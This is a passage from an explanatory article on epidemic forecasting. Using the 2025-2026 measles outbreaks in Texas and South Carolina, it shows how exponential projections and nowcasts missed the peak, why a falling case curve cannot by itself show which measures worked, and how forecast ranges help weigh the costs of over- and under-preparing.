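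Forecasts of how long the outbreak would last were also too pessimistic. In STAT's *Texas public health official predicts the measles outbreak could take a year*, Katherine Wells, director of public health in nearby Lubbock, warned that containing the outbreak could take a year. The last patient's rash appeared in early July, less than six months after the outbreak began.

### Measles in South Carolina

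A larger outbreak began in South Carolina in autumn 2025 and reached 997 cases. *Use of Nowcasting to Estimate Real-Time Transmission Trends During a Measles Outbreak*, by Miller, Routledge and colleagues, lists the case totals both as they stood at the time and after late reports had arrived, which allows a direct comparison of short and long forecasts.

The corrected total rose from 185 on 23 December to 424 on 6 January, a doubling time of about 12 days. The table extrapolates that growth to later dates.

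| Date in 2026 | Exponential forecast from 6 January | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | 640 | 611 |
| 23 January | 1,160 | 835 |
| 3 February | 2,230 | 930 |
| 17 February | 5,100 | 970 |

The forecast was 5% too high after one week and more than five times too high after six. But even a short forecast needs nearly complete case counts, and the figure of 424 was not available on 6 January. The reported total that day was 223. CDC's nowcast, an estimate of current cases that corrects for reporting delays, was 249, with a 90% range of 197 to 319. Extending the growth between the nowcasts of 23 December and 6 January would have given about 300 cases for 13 January, less than half the true number.

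The turning point was just as hard to see. Cases peaked on 13 and 14 January, but the nowcasts did not show a decline until 27 January. On 16 January, just after the peak, an emergency doctor in the state said that things were "about to get a lot worse" (Becker's Hospital Review, *With 600+ measles cases, South Carolina has largest outbreak in US*).

### Who or what deserves the credit?

Once the outbreak had faded, a headline carried by the Texas radio station KTBB, *After nearly 1,000 cases, here’s how South Carolina officials beat back* (2026), credited officials with the fall in cases. The case curve can't support that claim, because several other causes would have produced the same fall.

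Miller and colleagues think that holiday gatherings probably caused the surge in late December, in which case transmission would have dropped in January without any new measures. Depletion could also have contributed to the drop, because the outbreak was at times concentrated in groups with a limited number of unvaccinated members. Of 27 new cases announced on 9 December, 16 came from exposures at one church, according to a timeline by the news outlet Healthbeat (2026).

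Case records give better evidence than the curve that quarantine worked. In October, five unvaccinated students developed measles while in quarantine at home, and health officials found that they had exposed nobody else. Tracers had identified more than a third of the outbreak's cases before the rash appeared. These records show that quarantine prevented some infections, but not how many. School closures over the holidays limited its effect by delaying contact tracing. Vaccination probably contributed little at first, because the special clinics had given only 28 doses by the end of October.

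To attribute a decline to depletion, a forecaster would likewise need to show that most of the people at highest risk had been infected and that those still uninfected were avoiding infection despite exposures as risky as the earlier ones. A falling growth rate does not establish either point. If a health department misjudges the cause, it may stop measures that are working or keep measures that are no longer useful.

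### The costs of being wrong

Forecasts that are too low can leave hospitals and health departments short of staff. In December, South Carolina's incomplete case reports seemed to show a decline, but the nowcasts suggested cases were probably still rising. Partly for that reason, the state kept staffing high over the holidays and began hiring, shortly before cases surged. The country's 2,280 measles cases in 2025 cost more than $244 million, or about $107,000 each, according to CIDRAP's *2025 measles resurgence carries estimated $244 million price tag*.

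Forecasts that are too high waste money and can make people less willing to believe the next one. They can also lead governments to impose restrictions that do more harm than the infections they prevent. In January 2026, CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026) noted that the US would have more than 7,000 cases that year if every month matched January, but warned that the pace could change. South Carolina's cases peaked that month, and in October the national total was just over 4,000, according to WVOC's *US Measles Cases Top 4,000, CDC Reports Infections In 45 States* (2026).

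A forecast with a range lets officials weigh these harms for each decision. Suppose the city in the 7-day example is ordering a drug, each infection needs one course, and being one course short does four times as much harm as having one left over. The order that minimises expected harm has an 80% chance of being enough. Under the weights in the earlier table, that is 700,000 courses, although the central forecast is 500,000 infections. If a leftover course did four times as much harm as a missing one, the best order would be about 330,000.

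The range also helps when the central forecast is wrong. In *How many measles cases will be reported in the United States* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for 2025 was at one point 1,342 cases, far below the actual 2,280. But the same forecast gave a 30% chance of more than 2,000 cases, enough for a cautious health department to prepare for that many.

The final size is the wrong number to use for some decisions. In the 7-day example, random vaccination would have to cover 33% to 60% of the city to prevent the outbreak, even if the outbreak would have infected only 23% without a vaccine.
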